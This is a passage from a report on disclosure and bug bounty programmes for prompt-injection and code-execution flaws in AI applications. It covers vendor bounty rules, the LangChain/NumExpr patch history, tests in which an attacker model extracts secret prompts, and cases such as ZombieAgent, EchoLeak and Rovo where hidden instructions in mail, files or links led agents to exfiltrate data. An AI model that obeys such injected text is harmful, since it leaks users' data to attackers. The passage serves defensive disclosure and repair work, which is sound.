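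The study leaves out companies that merely add a chatbot to their website, so the retailer whose assistant Rein Security tested would not qualify. A hobby site like MathGPT probably wouldn't appear on Gartner's lists. Piao and colleagues' preliminary look at smaller vendors suggests that these vendors' policies rarely cover AI. The researchers also couldn't see the rules of private programmes. Their counts don't quite agree, since the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refused AI reports add up to 53, not 48, but the difference is too small to change the overall findings.

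They also compared the policies with 320 reported AI incidents. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports about such content. The incident database relies heavily on press coverage, and a quietly fixed security flaw may never reach it, so these figures don't show that companies neglect the most common problems.

The policy data ends in August 2025, and some of the biggest companies have changed their rules since.

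### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI was one of the eight companies with a separate, unpaid channel. On 25 March 2026, it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak the user's information or do something harmful. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time.

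The programme also covers other actions by OpenAI's agents that could plausibly cause material harm, and ways to bypass account restrictions. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope. The top reward is $7,500, for a report of a severe and consistently reproducible flaw with clear recommendations for reducing the harm, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

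OpenAI doesn't allow testing on other people's accounts without its permission, so someone testing a hijacking attack has to play both attacker and victim, for example by planting text in a web page and sending their own agent to read it.

The tester then has to estimate the attack's success rate, and a small number of trials can be misleading. If an attack works 60% of the time, there is about a one in six chance that it will succeed fewer than five times in ten trials and appear to miss the 50% threshold. A tester whose results are close to the threshold needs more trials, which add to the costs already described. A model update could also push the rate below 50% before OpenAI tries the attack.

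*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the threshold is too high because a flaw can do serious damage even if it works only once. It also quotes a more flexible passage from the programme's rules, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke. That passage is hard to reconcile with a strict 50% minimum, so someone with a serious attack that works 30% of the time may as well submit it and state the rate.

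*The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a blog post about designing these programmes, gives the example of an agent that makes a million tool calls a day, where an injection with an 8% success rate could cause 80,000 unauthorised transfers. That figure assumes the attacker's text reaches every call. If it reached only a thousand, there would be about 80 unauthorised transfers, still far too many to dismiss the flaw as unreliable.

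The rule makes more sense as a way to save OpenAI's staff time. At a 50% success rate, five tries are nearly always enough to see the attack work. At 8%, OpenAI would need 36 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. With the mid-priced agent from the earlier examples, those tries would cost about $17 in model charges, and staff time would probably cost more. That seems worth paying for a severe flaw. The blog post suggests asking reporters for the number of successes in at least 20 attempts, the model version and settings, and a record of one success. A company could then weigh a low success rate against the potential damage instead of rejecting the report automatically.

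### How the large vendors' rules differ

Anthropic's public bounty policy, dated 7 May 2026, covers flaws in its infrastructure and code but doesn't mention prompt injection by name. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to report those by email. Every bounty report needs a working demonstration. Testers must also put their HackerOne name in a header on each request, which should make it easy for Anthropic to tell their traffic from an attacker's. A small operator could ask for a similar header and avoid spending hours investigating odd requests.

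Anthropic pays for some jailbreaks through a separate programme that people must apply to join. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across many questions, if it gets past the company's safeguards and reveals detailed information about biological threats. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and get free access to a copy of the protected model for testing. Ordinary disclosure policies tend not to specify who pays for testing.

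Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in Copilot, with code injection in the highest-paid group. A critical code-injection flaw earns $30,000 with a high-quality report and $10,000 with a low-quality one. Microsoft normally pays nothing for a prompt injection that affects only the attacker, a leak of the assistant's hidden instructions, or model output that only looks like the result of running code.

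Google launched its dedicated AI programme in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reported that its managers admitted the scope of the earlier rewards "wasn't always clear". Google pays for what an injection achieves, such as a harmful action or the theft of a user's data, and pays more for flaws in more important products.

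OpenAI's separate security bounty excludes Python that runs inside ChatGPT's sandbox, because running code there is an intended feature. Anyone reporting a suspected sandbox escape must include output that identifies the machine. A correct checksum would therefore not prove a flaw to OpenAI, although it would be useful evidence for a small maths site.

| Company | Injection that harms another user | Jailbreak | Overloading the service |
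|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Accepted if it works at least half the time | Out of scope, apart from occasional private programmes | Accepts some ways around rate limits |
| Anthropic | Not named; must be a flaw in its infrastructure or code | Separate programme, by application | Excluded |
| Google | Accepted if it has a clear security impact | Not rewarded | Accepted if it affects other users |
| Microsoft | Accepted | Not normally rewarded | Not normally rewarded |

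The entry on rate limits comes from DIGIT's account of OpenAI's safety programme, and the forum post lists Google's rule on overloading. None of these rules allows testers to cause an outage.

Vendors often pay much less than their maximum rewards. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for an exceptional security report to $172,000 including bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes agent hijacks that stole keys, for which Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500.

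### Whether to pay for flaws that nobody can fix directly

OpenAI excludes model safety issues from its security bounty because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A slightly reworded jailbreak might still work after OpenAI blocked the original, so the company could pay for the same weakness indefinitely.

Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* adds practical objections to paying for jailbreaks. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to judge. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is difficult to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. Payment might also attract many more weak reports, and the pause in Google's open-source programme shows how much trouble those can cause.

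Piao and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a company should pay for a flaw that leaks sensitive data whether the cause is SQL injection or prompt injection. The blog post points out that a company can reduce the harm without retraining the model, for instance by filtering output or restricting a tool. Google accepts this in a related programme, whose *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* describe abuse risks as often inherent to product features but still invite reports so that Google can add protections.

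Anthropic's jailbreak programme also shows that a bounty can work without a permanent fix. It tests a particular set of safeguards, which Anthropic can improve after each successful attack. It is less clear whether such programmes find enough to justify their cost. The forum post argues for expanding them, but acknowledges that they may make a negligible difference and recommends that companies study the question.

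The objection is convincing for a stream of prompts that make a chatbot swear, but weak for applications that act on the model's answers. MathGPT's operator couldn't make GPT-3 immune to prompt injection, but could have kept the API key away from the code GPT-3 wrote. Companies also partly determine how much an unfixable weakness matters. For example, making an agent ask before it sends an email reduces an injection that drafts a fraudulent one from a serious flaw to a nuisance.

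The best test is therefore whether the company could change something to reduce the harm. OpenAI's safety programme applies a version of this test to flaws outside its listed categories and may reward reports of them if there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A reporter who can name such a step has a good answer to a company that calls the flaw unfixable.

### What to put in the report

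A report to a small operator doesn't need to be long. The table shows what one might contain for a maths site like MathGPT.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Possible harm | A visitor can make the site run Python of their choosing, which could expose its API key |
| Path to the sink | The question goes into a prompt, the model writes code, and the site runs it |
| Evidence | The site returned the correct checksum of a made-up phrase; this doesn't show whether it uses a sandbox |
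| Trials | A limit of five, set beforehand; one failure, then one success |
| Time and account | Start and end times, with the account name if there is one |
| Model | Unknown |
| Estimated cost | Two questions, probably under 6 cents in total |
| Secrets seen | None |
| Proposed fix | Run the code in a separate process with no access to the server's settings or files, and stop it after five seconds |
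| Attachment | A stub test that fails until the operator makes this change |

The path to the sink is the most useful part of the report, because the operator can follow it in the source code without calling the model. An outsider may have to guess some of the path and should say which parts are guesses.

A reporter should gather only enough evidence to show that the flaw is probably real. OpenAI and Microsoft both exclude cases where a model only simulates running code, so the reporter should confirm that the code ran before writing the report. The number of trials reported must include the failed ones.

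The cost estimate is mainly for small operators. Together with the times, it helps them find the test in their logs and check whether anyone else has been sending similar requests. It also shows those on a tight budget that the tester has thought about the bill.

If a secret did appear, the report should give its name, when and where it appeared, and confirmation that the tester has deleted every copy. It should not include the secret itself, because that would put another copy in an inbox. OpenAI tells testers who come across other people's data to stop, report it immediately and delete it. Anthropic requires testers to report any data they access by accident.

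The proposed fix can be a sentence or two long, and the operator may know a better fix. Some companies expect reports to suggest one, and OpenAI's safety programme gives its top reward only to reports that do.

Reporters who use AI to find flaws or write reports need to check the results themselves. Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical, and a hobbyist who receives one could spend an evening and some model calls looking for a flaw that doesn't exist.

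## How operators patch the flaw and check the patch

An operator who receives a credible report should make the flaw harmless before trying to repair it, even if part of the application has to go offline. A good repair may take days, and an attacker may already be using the flaw.

### Containing the damage

On a maths site, the quickest safe step is to stop running the code the model writes. The site can show a notice instead, or let the model answer without running code, which will make some answers wrong. Either option takes a few minutes and costs nothing. NVIDIA similarly advised LangChain users to avoid the vulnerable components or write their own until a fix was available.

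If the interpreter could read the API key, the operator should cancel the key, whether or not the reporter saw it. A thief who has the key can call the model directly, so switching off the interpreter won't stop them. The operator should put the new key on the server only after the interpreter is off, or the new key could leak too. The operator should also replace any other secrets the interpreter could reach, such as database passwords.

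A spending cap limits the loss if a key leaks again. A site that normally spends $1 a day on model calls might set a daily cap of $3, which pays for about 430 questions at 0.7 cents each. But one person could send 430 questions early in the day and shut everyone else out until the next. Limiting each visitor to 20 questions a day would make this harder, since the attacker would need more than 20 accounts or internet addresses.

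The operator should copy the logs before restarting or rebuilding the server, since some hosting services delete old ones. Signs of earlier abuse include questions with no maths in them, model-written code that opens files or contacts other machines, and calculations that ran far too long. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* recommends monitoring the activity of agents that can run code, and an operator who already does this will have many more records to check.

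The model provider's usage records are just as important, because the application's logs don't include calls that a thief makes directly to the provider. If the logs show 400 questions in a week and the application makes two model calls per question, the provider should have recorded about 800 calls. If it recorded 2,900, someone or something else made the other 2,100.

An attacker who could run code on the server may have been able to edit its logs, so clean logs don't prove that nobody broke in. If anything suggests that someone other than the reporter ran code, the operator should rebuild the server from a clean copy, because repairing the application won't remove a program that an intruder left behind.

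### How LangChain replaced its interpreter

Repairs can be hard to get right, as LangChain's maths helper shows. After the first public report of its flaw on 30 January 2023 and two more on 13 and 17 February, a developer proposed a patch that relied on `eval`, a Python function that runs a single expression. The patch stopped some of the attacks in the original report, but an expression can still start a system command. Other developers pointed out that the patch was incomplete. According to Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, the security firm Include Security later traced the repairs and judged this one "almost as bad as the initial problem".

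NVIDIA requested a CVE in late March, and OSV's advisory for the flaw, *GHSA-fprp-p869-w6q2* (2023), came out on 5 April, 65 days after the first report. It rated the severity 9.8 out of 10.

LangChain eventually fixed the flaw by removing the Python interpreter from the maths helper and sending the model's output to NumExpr, a library for evaluating mathematical expressions. In a note stored with LangChain's *Agent Benchmarking* notebook, the developer argues that a calculator should accept only mathematical expressions, while tools that need to run general code require other protections, such as a restricted container. The new version got the same score as the old one on a small set of maths questions. In code LangChain published later, the helper gives NumExpr an empty set of global variables and adds only the constants pi and e.

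NVIDIA lists 0.0.141 as the fixed version, while Safety, a vulnerability database, lists 0.0.142. The difference hardly matters to an operator who installs the latest version. OSV's list of affected versions is more of a problem because it ends at 0.0.131, so an operator who relied on it could have assumed that any version from 0.0.132 to 0.0.140 was safe, although the fix came later.

The fixed version still allowed code injection because NumExpr passed its input to `eval`. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (September 2023) records that an attacker could run arbitrary code through NumExpr in LangChain 0.0.245. Miggo's *CVE 2023 39631* lists every LangChain version before 0.0.308 and every NumExpr version before 2.8.5 as vulnerable. An operator who installed the first fix and stopped checking would have remained exposed.

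NumExpr's developers responded by adding a filter that rejected semicolons, colons, double underscores and most ways of reaching an object's internal attributes. According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, the filter also blocked some legitimate input, including some numbers in scientific notation and variable names used by the data library pandas. The developers loosened the filter over the next few releases and added a setting that turns it off. An operator who depends on the filter needs to check that setting and retest after each update.

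In July 2023, LangChain (2023) began moving components with CVEs out of its core library into a separate package, with "zero changes to functionality". The components listed for the move included the one that ran model-written database queries, but not the maths helper. Ten days later, LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved all components with CVEs. NVIDIA likewise wrote that LangChain had removed the affected components from the core library, but the repaired maths helper was still in it in later versions. LangChain's *LLMMathChain* documentation now places the helper in a package for older components, marks it as deprecated and recommends an agent with a calculator tool instead. Its example calculator still uses NumExpr.

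Moving risky code into another package makes people less likely to use it by accident, but doesn't repair it. Include Security found this problem in a LangChain component that ran model-written code on tables of data. The National Vulnerability Database advised people to upgrade to version 0.0.325, which suggested that the flaw was fixed, but LangChain had only moved the component to its experimental directory, where the attack still worked. An automated assistant had also closed three unresolved discussions about a proper fix. Consumer Reports, which had been using the component, reconsidered whether it needed a Python interpreter and began trying alternatives.

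### Filters, stricter prompts and different models

An operator can make an attack less likely by filtering users' questions, rewriting the prompt or choosing a more resistant model. But the application still passes the model's answers to the interpreter, which will run any malicious answer that gets through.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations, including one with no defence, of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro with three secrets in its prompt. The attacker was a second copy of the same model that learned from its failures. It wrote ten attacks per round, revised the most successful ones and tried new approaches when it got stuck. Each defence faced 500 rounds, or 5,000 attacks, unless it broke first.

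The table shows roughly how many attacks it took to get a near-complete leak from each defence, and what those attacks would cost an operator at 0.7 cents each.

| Defence | Attacks before a near-complete leak | Cost to the operator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filter on the user's text | 390 | $2.73 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 490 | $3.43 |
| Markers around the user's text | 840 | $5.88 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 2,470 | $17.29 |
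| Security rules at the start and end of the prompt | 2,770 | $19.39 |
| Filter on the model's answer | None in 5,000 | $35.00 |
| All of these combined | None in 5,000 | $35.00 |

Short tests were misleading. In the first 250 attacks, placing the rules at both ends of the prompt allowed only one small leak. Later attacks on the same defence extracted nearly everything, so an operator who stopped testing after the first 250 would probably have been wrongly satisfied. Breakthroughs usually came suddenly, after hundreds or thousands of failed attempts.

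The filter on the model's answers blocked any response containing text from the secret prompt. Deep and colleagues tested it in three runs on its own and three with the other defences, with 5,000 attacks per run, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of that size would make 30,000.

This perfect result is less impressive than it looks because the researchers detected leaks much as the filter did, by searching for exact text. The paper acknowledges that both could have missed a secret that the model encoded or spelled out letter by letter. The study also tested only for leaked secrets, used a model with its safety filters turned off, and came partly from Swept AI, a company that sells security testing. It is good evidence that a persistent attacker can get past defences that depend on the model, but weak evidence that an answer filter is enough.

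On a maths site, such a filter would stop injected code from displaying the API key as plain text, but the code could still encode the key before displaying it, or delete files and then return a normal answer.

The weaker defences helped when combined. With the answer filter removed but all the others in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and none revealed a complete secret. That may justify combining several weaker defences on an application where a leak would be embarrassing but not disastrous.

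Changing the model can also slow an attacker down. Without added defences, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed their full prompts within 100 attacks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 3,000 to reach its worst leak. But each model attacked itself, so Claude's result could partly reflect a less effective attacker. All three models eventually leaked all three secrets. Neither replacing nor retraining a model removes the risk, because no mechanism inside a model can guarantee that it will never write hostile code.

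### Checking code before it runs

An operator can also inspect the model's code just before the interpreter receives it. This is the right place for a check, but a list of forbidden words is a poor way to do it. PALChain, another LangChain component, solved problems by having a model write Python. Its developers fixed a code-execution flaw, but attackers could get around the fix by importing other Python code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2023-44467* (2023). The developers fixed that too, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026) records a way around the second fix.

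A stricter approach is to list what the code may contain and reject everything else. For a maths helper, the list might include numbers, brackets, a few arithmetic operations and named functions such as square root. The program then calculates the answer itself and never gives the text to Python.

### Repairs at the sink

A narrow calculator removes the path to the interpreter, as long as it doesn't contain a general interpreter itself. LangChain more than once used a maths library that did. In October 2023, about a month after the CVE for NumExpr, it added a helper for symbolic maths that used a different library. GitLab's *CVE-2024-46946* (2024) records that this library also called `eval` and let attackers run arbitrary code. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) describes a similar problem in a maths library that some AI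 applications use. Before choosing a calculator, an operator should read its source or documentation to find out how it evaluates expressions.

Some maths sites need more than a calculator, for instance to solve equations step by step or draw graphs. They may have to keep Python but run it in isolation. NVIDIA argues in *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* that cleaning up model-written code isn't enough, because attackers can evade filters and misuse trusted library functions.

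Isolation limits what an attacker's code can do but still lets it reach the interpreter. The isolated process should have no access to secrets, the server's files or the network, and the operator should limit its running time and memory. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine or something similar, so that the sandbox has its own kernel, the central part of an operating system. An ordinary container shares the server's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let the attacker's code escape. If the code has to use the network, NVIDIA recommends asking the user to approve each connection separately.

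A hosted sandbox can cost more than the model. Operators can avoid that charge by running the sandbox on their own server, but then they have to maintain it.

Some framework makers provide a sandbox, but operators have to choose to use it. NVIDIA reported a flaw in PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about tables of data. According to a CERT/CC notice by Cullen (2025), the vendor responded by adding three security levels, one of which turns the protections off, and separately released a sandbox. An operator can't tell from the version number alone which of these protections an installation is using.

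Reducing permissions works much like isolation. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian discuss a chatbot that turns questions into database commands and runs them from an account with access to every table. Its prompt can forbid commands that delete or change data, but prompt injection can get around that rule. If the account could only read a table of job listings, the database would reject a command to delete it no matter what the model wrote. The attacker could still read every listing, so the table shouldn't contain anything private.

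None of these repairs stops people from wasting model calls. A visitor could still persuade the model to write a long poem, and the operator would pay for the tokens even if the calculator rejected the result. The operator needs to limit the length of answers as well as the number of questions.

### Having a language model write the patch

An operator might give the report to an AI coding agent and install whatever it produces. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* tested how well this works using LiLCVE, its own collection of 116 vulnerabilities. In 41 of these, an attacker has to go through a language model. The other 75 are more conventional flaws in software built around such models. Twenty of the 41 involve running generated code or expressions, as the maths helper did.

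The researchers tested all 20 combinations of five repair tools and four models. A repair counted as successful only if the program built correctly, blocked every test attack and still did its normal job. The tests replayed fixed hostile outputs instead of calling a live model, so they checked the application's code and not whether a model would produce such outputs.

On average, the combinations repaired 25.8% of the flaws that involved a model, compared with about 37% of the conventional ones. The best combination, the coding agent OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, repaired 22 of the 41, including 15 of the 20 that involved running generated code or expressions. GPT-4o, a much older model, repaired only three to five flaws with any tool. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.2-Codex, so an operator could expect better results today. The average cost per successful repair ranged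 from 7 cents to $10.11, depending on the combination.

The reason for the gap between the two groups is less certain. Correct patches for flaws involving a model were longer, with a median of 43 changed lines compared with 14. After the researchers accounted for all the other factors they considered, such as programming language and severity, the odds of successfully repairing these flaws were still 22% lower. But they don't report whether a difference that small could be due to chance.

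Operators can learn more from how the repairs failed than from the averages. Depending on the tool, 27% to 44% of failed repairs kept the application working but left at least one attack open. Another 11% to 25% blocked the attacks but broke something users needed.

In one case, a model-written database command could create files on the server. A coding agent's patch blocked commands containing certain words, including "attach", so it also rejected harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. The human developers instead configured the database to refuse the dangerous action. In another case, an agent's patch cleaned the HTML in ordinary chat messages but missed messages that reached the page by a different route. The developers' patch cleaned everything just before display. An operator reviewing an AI-written patch should therefore look for every route by which untrusted text can reach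 the point where it is run or displayed, and prefer a patch that covers all of them in one place.

### Checking each change to the maths helper

The table lists changes an operator might make to a maths helper and how to check each one. The checks marked "none" use a stub in place of the model.

| Change | Harm it stops | How to check it | Live model calls |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Cancel the exposed key | Further spending with that key | Try the old key and confirm that the provider rejects it | None completed |
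| Cap spending on the new key | A bill above the cap | Give a test key a tiny cap and confirm that calls stop | A few |
| Filter users' questions | Some attacks | Send many different attacks | 300 or more |
| Rewrite the prompt | Some attacks | Send many different attacks | 300 or more |
| Change the model | Some attacks | Send many different attacks, and repeat after model updates | 300 or more |
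| Replace Python with a narrow calculator | Running an attacker's program | Return hostile code and expressions, which the calculator must reject | None |
| Run Python without secrets or file access | Theft of keys and files | Return code that looks for a made-up secret and a test file | None |
| Block network access | Sending data out or attacking other machines | Return code that contacts a test server owned by the operator | None |
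| Limit time and memory | Hanging or crashing the server | Return a computation that never ends and one that needs too much memory | None |
| Limit questions and answer length | Some excessive model charges | Send too many questions, and check the length limit in each request to the stub | None |

The operator probably doesn't need every change in the table. A site that only does arithmetic could use a safe calculator with a time limit, since even a calculator can get stuck on an enormous number. A site that needs Python should use all the isolation measures together, because blocking the network won't protect local files and hiding the key won't prevent a crash.

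Testing the sink takes far fewer model calls than testing a prompt filter because the test starts with the hostile code, so it doesn't matter which question might have led the model to write it. A prompt filter has to handle every wording an attacker might try, and the operator can test only a sample. Even if 300 attacks in a row fail, similar ones could still succeed up to about 1% of the time.

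If the operator rewrites the mid-priced agent's prompt five times and runs 300 trials on each version, the trials cost about $700. The operator can rerun the fixed tests for free after every change.

A fixed set of tests can miss a flaw. LangChain's switch to NumExpr might well have passed a test based on the original attacks, because those used ordinary Python programs and the remaining flaw needed a specially written expression. For a calculator, the operator should therefore test several kinds of hostile expression and check the source for a hidden interpreter. Isolation is easier to test thoroughly, because a tester can run any Python code in the sandbox and try to get out.

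Each security test should fail on the old version and pass on the new one. If it passes on both, it may not be testing the flaw. LiLCVE applied this rule to its security tests and kept a functionality test only if it passed on both versions. The result was 429 security tests and 411 functionality tests, nearly four of each per flaw. An operator of a small site could start with two or three of each.

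LangChain's developers also test the maths helper with a fake model. The test code shown by Supermodel Tools includes a question about the square root of 2 and a check that the helper raises an error when the model's answer has the wrong format. An operator can add hostile answers to tests like these and run them as regression tests after every update. This would be especially useful with a library like NumExpr, whose developers have changed its filter several times.

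The operator should check the version number on the live server and the settings that turn on the sandbox, because passing tests on a developer's computer don't show that the server is running the repaired version. The operator should then ask the site one ordinary maths question, which takes one or two model calls, to check that legitimate users can get an answer.

### Asking the reporter to try again

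The person who found the flaw is well placed to look for mistakes in the patch, because they know how the first attack worked and didn't write the patch. The operator should invite them to retest and should pay for the model calls, since the retest benefits the operator. The invitation should specify when they may test, which account to use, how many requests they may send and which made-up secret on the server they may look for.

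Asking five questions of a maths helper that makes two model calls per question would cost about 7 cents. The reporter could use the first two to repeat the original attack and the other three to try different wordings. If the repair is mainly a prompt filter, the reporter will need hundreds of trials. These should run in a test copy with its own capped key so that they don't use up the customers' allowance.

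If all the attacks fail, the reporter can't tell from the outside whether the sink is safe or the model just refused this time. The operator can resolve this by sharing the patch and the test results. A reporter who reads the patch may also find a gap without calling the model, as other developers did with LangChain's first proposed fix. If the code is confidential, the operator can describe the change and run any extra stub tests the reporter suggests.

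Reporters have no duty to retest the patch, and some won't have time. In that case, the operator should ask someone else who didn't write the patch to retest it. Whoever retests it should record the date, the versions of the application and model, the number of attempts and the result. If an attack still works, the operator should switch the interpreter off again and add that attack to the regression tests before trying another repair.

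## What vendors did with reports, and when to publish

An outside reporter usually can't see whether the vendor is working on a fix, which makes it hard to decide how long to wait before publishing. Earlier cases give some idea of how long vendors take to fix flaws.

### How long repairs took

On 26 September 2025, the security firm Radware told OpenAI about a group of ChatGPT flaws it calls ZombieAgent. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions. If that person later asked ChatGPT to do something with their inbox, ChatGPT could send their private data to the attacker. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the bounty platform Bugcrowd replied within two hours and had reproduced the attack four days after the report. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, 77 days after Bugcrowd had reproduced the attack.

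Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, took much longer to fix its AI assistant, Rovo. When a signed-in user clicked an attacker's link, Rovo ran the prompt in the link and could send private documents to an outside server. loacker, who found the flaw, dates the report to 4 November 2025 in *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*. Atlassian paid $6,000 on 6 January 2026 but didn't deploy a fix on its servers until 8 July. loacker then confirmed in a retest that the fix worked.

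OpenAI's and Atlassian's programmes had both accepted the flaw long before the fix, so a more convincing report probably wouldn't have sped things up.

Microsoft was slow for a different reason. In January 2025, Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract information from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft first tried and failed to block the attack's routes through each affected app. Microsoft had a fix ready by April but held it back after its engineers found related problems in May.

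| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---:|
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | January 2025 | By June 2025 | Nearly 5 months |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days |
| Rovo, through a link | 4 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | 246 days |
| Rovo, through a file | 23 May 2026 | Still open on 5 August 2026 | At least 74 days |

The last flaw in the table used hidden instructions in a file that the victim gave to Rovo. The security firm PromptArmor reported it and received a case number two days later. It says it heard nothing more, despite following up in June and July. It published *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* on 5 August, and The Hacker News (2026) could not confirm a fix as of 8 August.

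These cases may be slower than average, because a finder has more to write about when a vendor takes eight months to fix a flaw than when it takes a week.

### When many vendors have the same flaw

Whisper Leak lets an eavesdropper who can see encrypted traffic, such as an internet provider, use the size and timing of the packets to guess what someone is discussing with a chatbot. It isn't a prompt injection, but it allows a comparison of vendors' responses because two researchers reported it to many companies at once. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) report that they began notifying 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to fix it, and several never replied.

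The paper doesn't give the number of refusals, and its figure of 28 providers is doubtful. The researchers tested 28 models from only 11 hosts, so they may have counted models as providers. The four named fixes would be 14% of 28 providers but 36% of 11. Both researchers worked at Microsoft, whose security team helped them contact the other companies, so an unknown outsider might have had even less success.

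A fix didn't always remove the flaw. Microsoft's defence, which adds random padding to each piece of the answer, lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, on a scale where 100% means it detects the chosen topic perfectly. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably too small to matter in practice with current techniques.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) received more replies to their reports, but few fixes. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, they tried to extract the hidden instructions of 1,200 applications on six platforms and succeeded with 1,064. All six platforms acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the problem medium severity, and the other four gave it no rating. The researchers consider the problem unresolved.

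About 17 of the leaked prompts contained API keys or other access secrets. Their developers could replace the keys and move the new ones out of the prompts without waiting for the platform to stop the leaks. The researchers sent each attack text to every application ten times, which would cost about $84 per text at 0.7 cents a request.

Some vendors leave reported flaws open for months. Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, summarises 15 reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger published daily in the first half of August 2025 on tools such as ChatGPT, Claude Code and Google's Jules. Vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but Willison found "an alarming number" still open after 90 or 120 days. He suspects that fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful. According to the title of one report, Rehberger spent $500 testing the coding agent Devin, so its vendor did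 not bear the cost of those tests.

### Why hosted services often get no CVE

Only two of the 15 reports in Willison's list have a CVE number beside them. They concern Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that people install on their own computers.

A CVE is most obviously useful when users have something to update, and users of a hosted service don't. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) says that cloud companies therefore used to keep quiet about flaws unless customers had to act. The CVE Program's rules once supported this. Microsoft's *Anatomy of a cloud service security update* (2022) quotes a 2019 rule that allowed a CVE for a cloud flaw if customers or other companies had to act to resolve it. According to The Record's *Debate rages over Microsoft vulnerability practices after Follina, Azure issues*, Microsoft defended the practice when the head of the security firm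 Tenable criticised Microsoft's handling of cloud flaws.

Atlassian's *Security Bulletin* (2026) from June lists CVEs, affected versions and fixed versions for Bamboo, which customers run on their own servers. But when The Hacker News searched in early August for a CVE for either flaw in Atlassian's Rovo, it found none.

Without a notice, users can't check whether anyone attacked them before the repair. The Rovo link flaw was open for at least eight months, and loacker demonstrated it by stealing an API key from a Confluence page. A company that kept keys in Confluence might want to replace them if it knew about the flaw. Attackers do sometimes exploit flaws in hosted services before vendors patch them. Security Point Break (2026) gives the example of a 2025 flaw in Power Pages, Microsoft's website builder.

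Other vendors also lose the chance to look for the same mistake in their own products. In April 2025, nearly seven months before loacker's report, Tenable told OpenAI that a link could load and run a prompt in ChatGPT, much the same weakness that Rovo had. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* says OpenAI added protections against this.

EchoLeak did get a CVE, probably because Microsoft had changed its policy. In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would assign CVEs to critical cloud flaws even if customers didn't need to take any action. It also added a filter so customers could hide them. The copy of EchoLeak's record at GCVE (2025) includes Microsoft's severity rating of 9.3 out of 10, which is critical, and a tag for flaws that exist only in hosted services.

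The US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw at 7.5, which is high but not critical. If Microsoft had agreed, its policy wouldn't have required a CVE. The CVE record has only one sentence of description and no dates of exposure. Customers can learn from it that there was a serious flaw, but they would need Aim Security's account to work out what to look for in their logs.

### What the CVE rules require now

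The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. A numbering authority is an organisation that may assign CVEs, and large companies are often the authority for their own products. Under the rules, an authority should disclose a flaw and assign a CVE if either the flaw could cause significant harm or anyone besides the authority or the supplier needs to act or assess the risk.

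An authority deciding whether to assign a CVE must not base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules name cloud services and AI as examples. It can therefore no longer refuse a CVE just because the flaw is in a hosted AI service. A record that covers only hosted services must carry the same tag as EchoLeak's record.

A vendor still has wide discretion to refuse to assign a CVE, because "should" in these rules means recommended and the authority judges what counts as significant harm. But a reporter can challenge a refusal once the flaw is public. If the vendor's authority refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, that body must have another authority assign a CVE within a further 72 hours.

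CVE Numbering Authorities must also accept CVE requests through a channel whose terms don't restrict assigning or publishing a CVE. A company that accepts requests only through a bounty programme that requires secrecy therefore loses its right to decide first whether to assign one.

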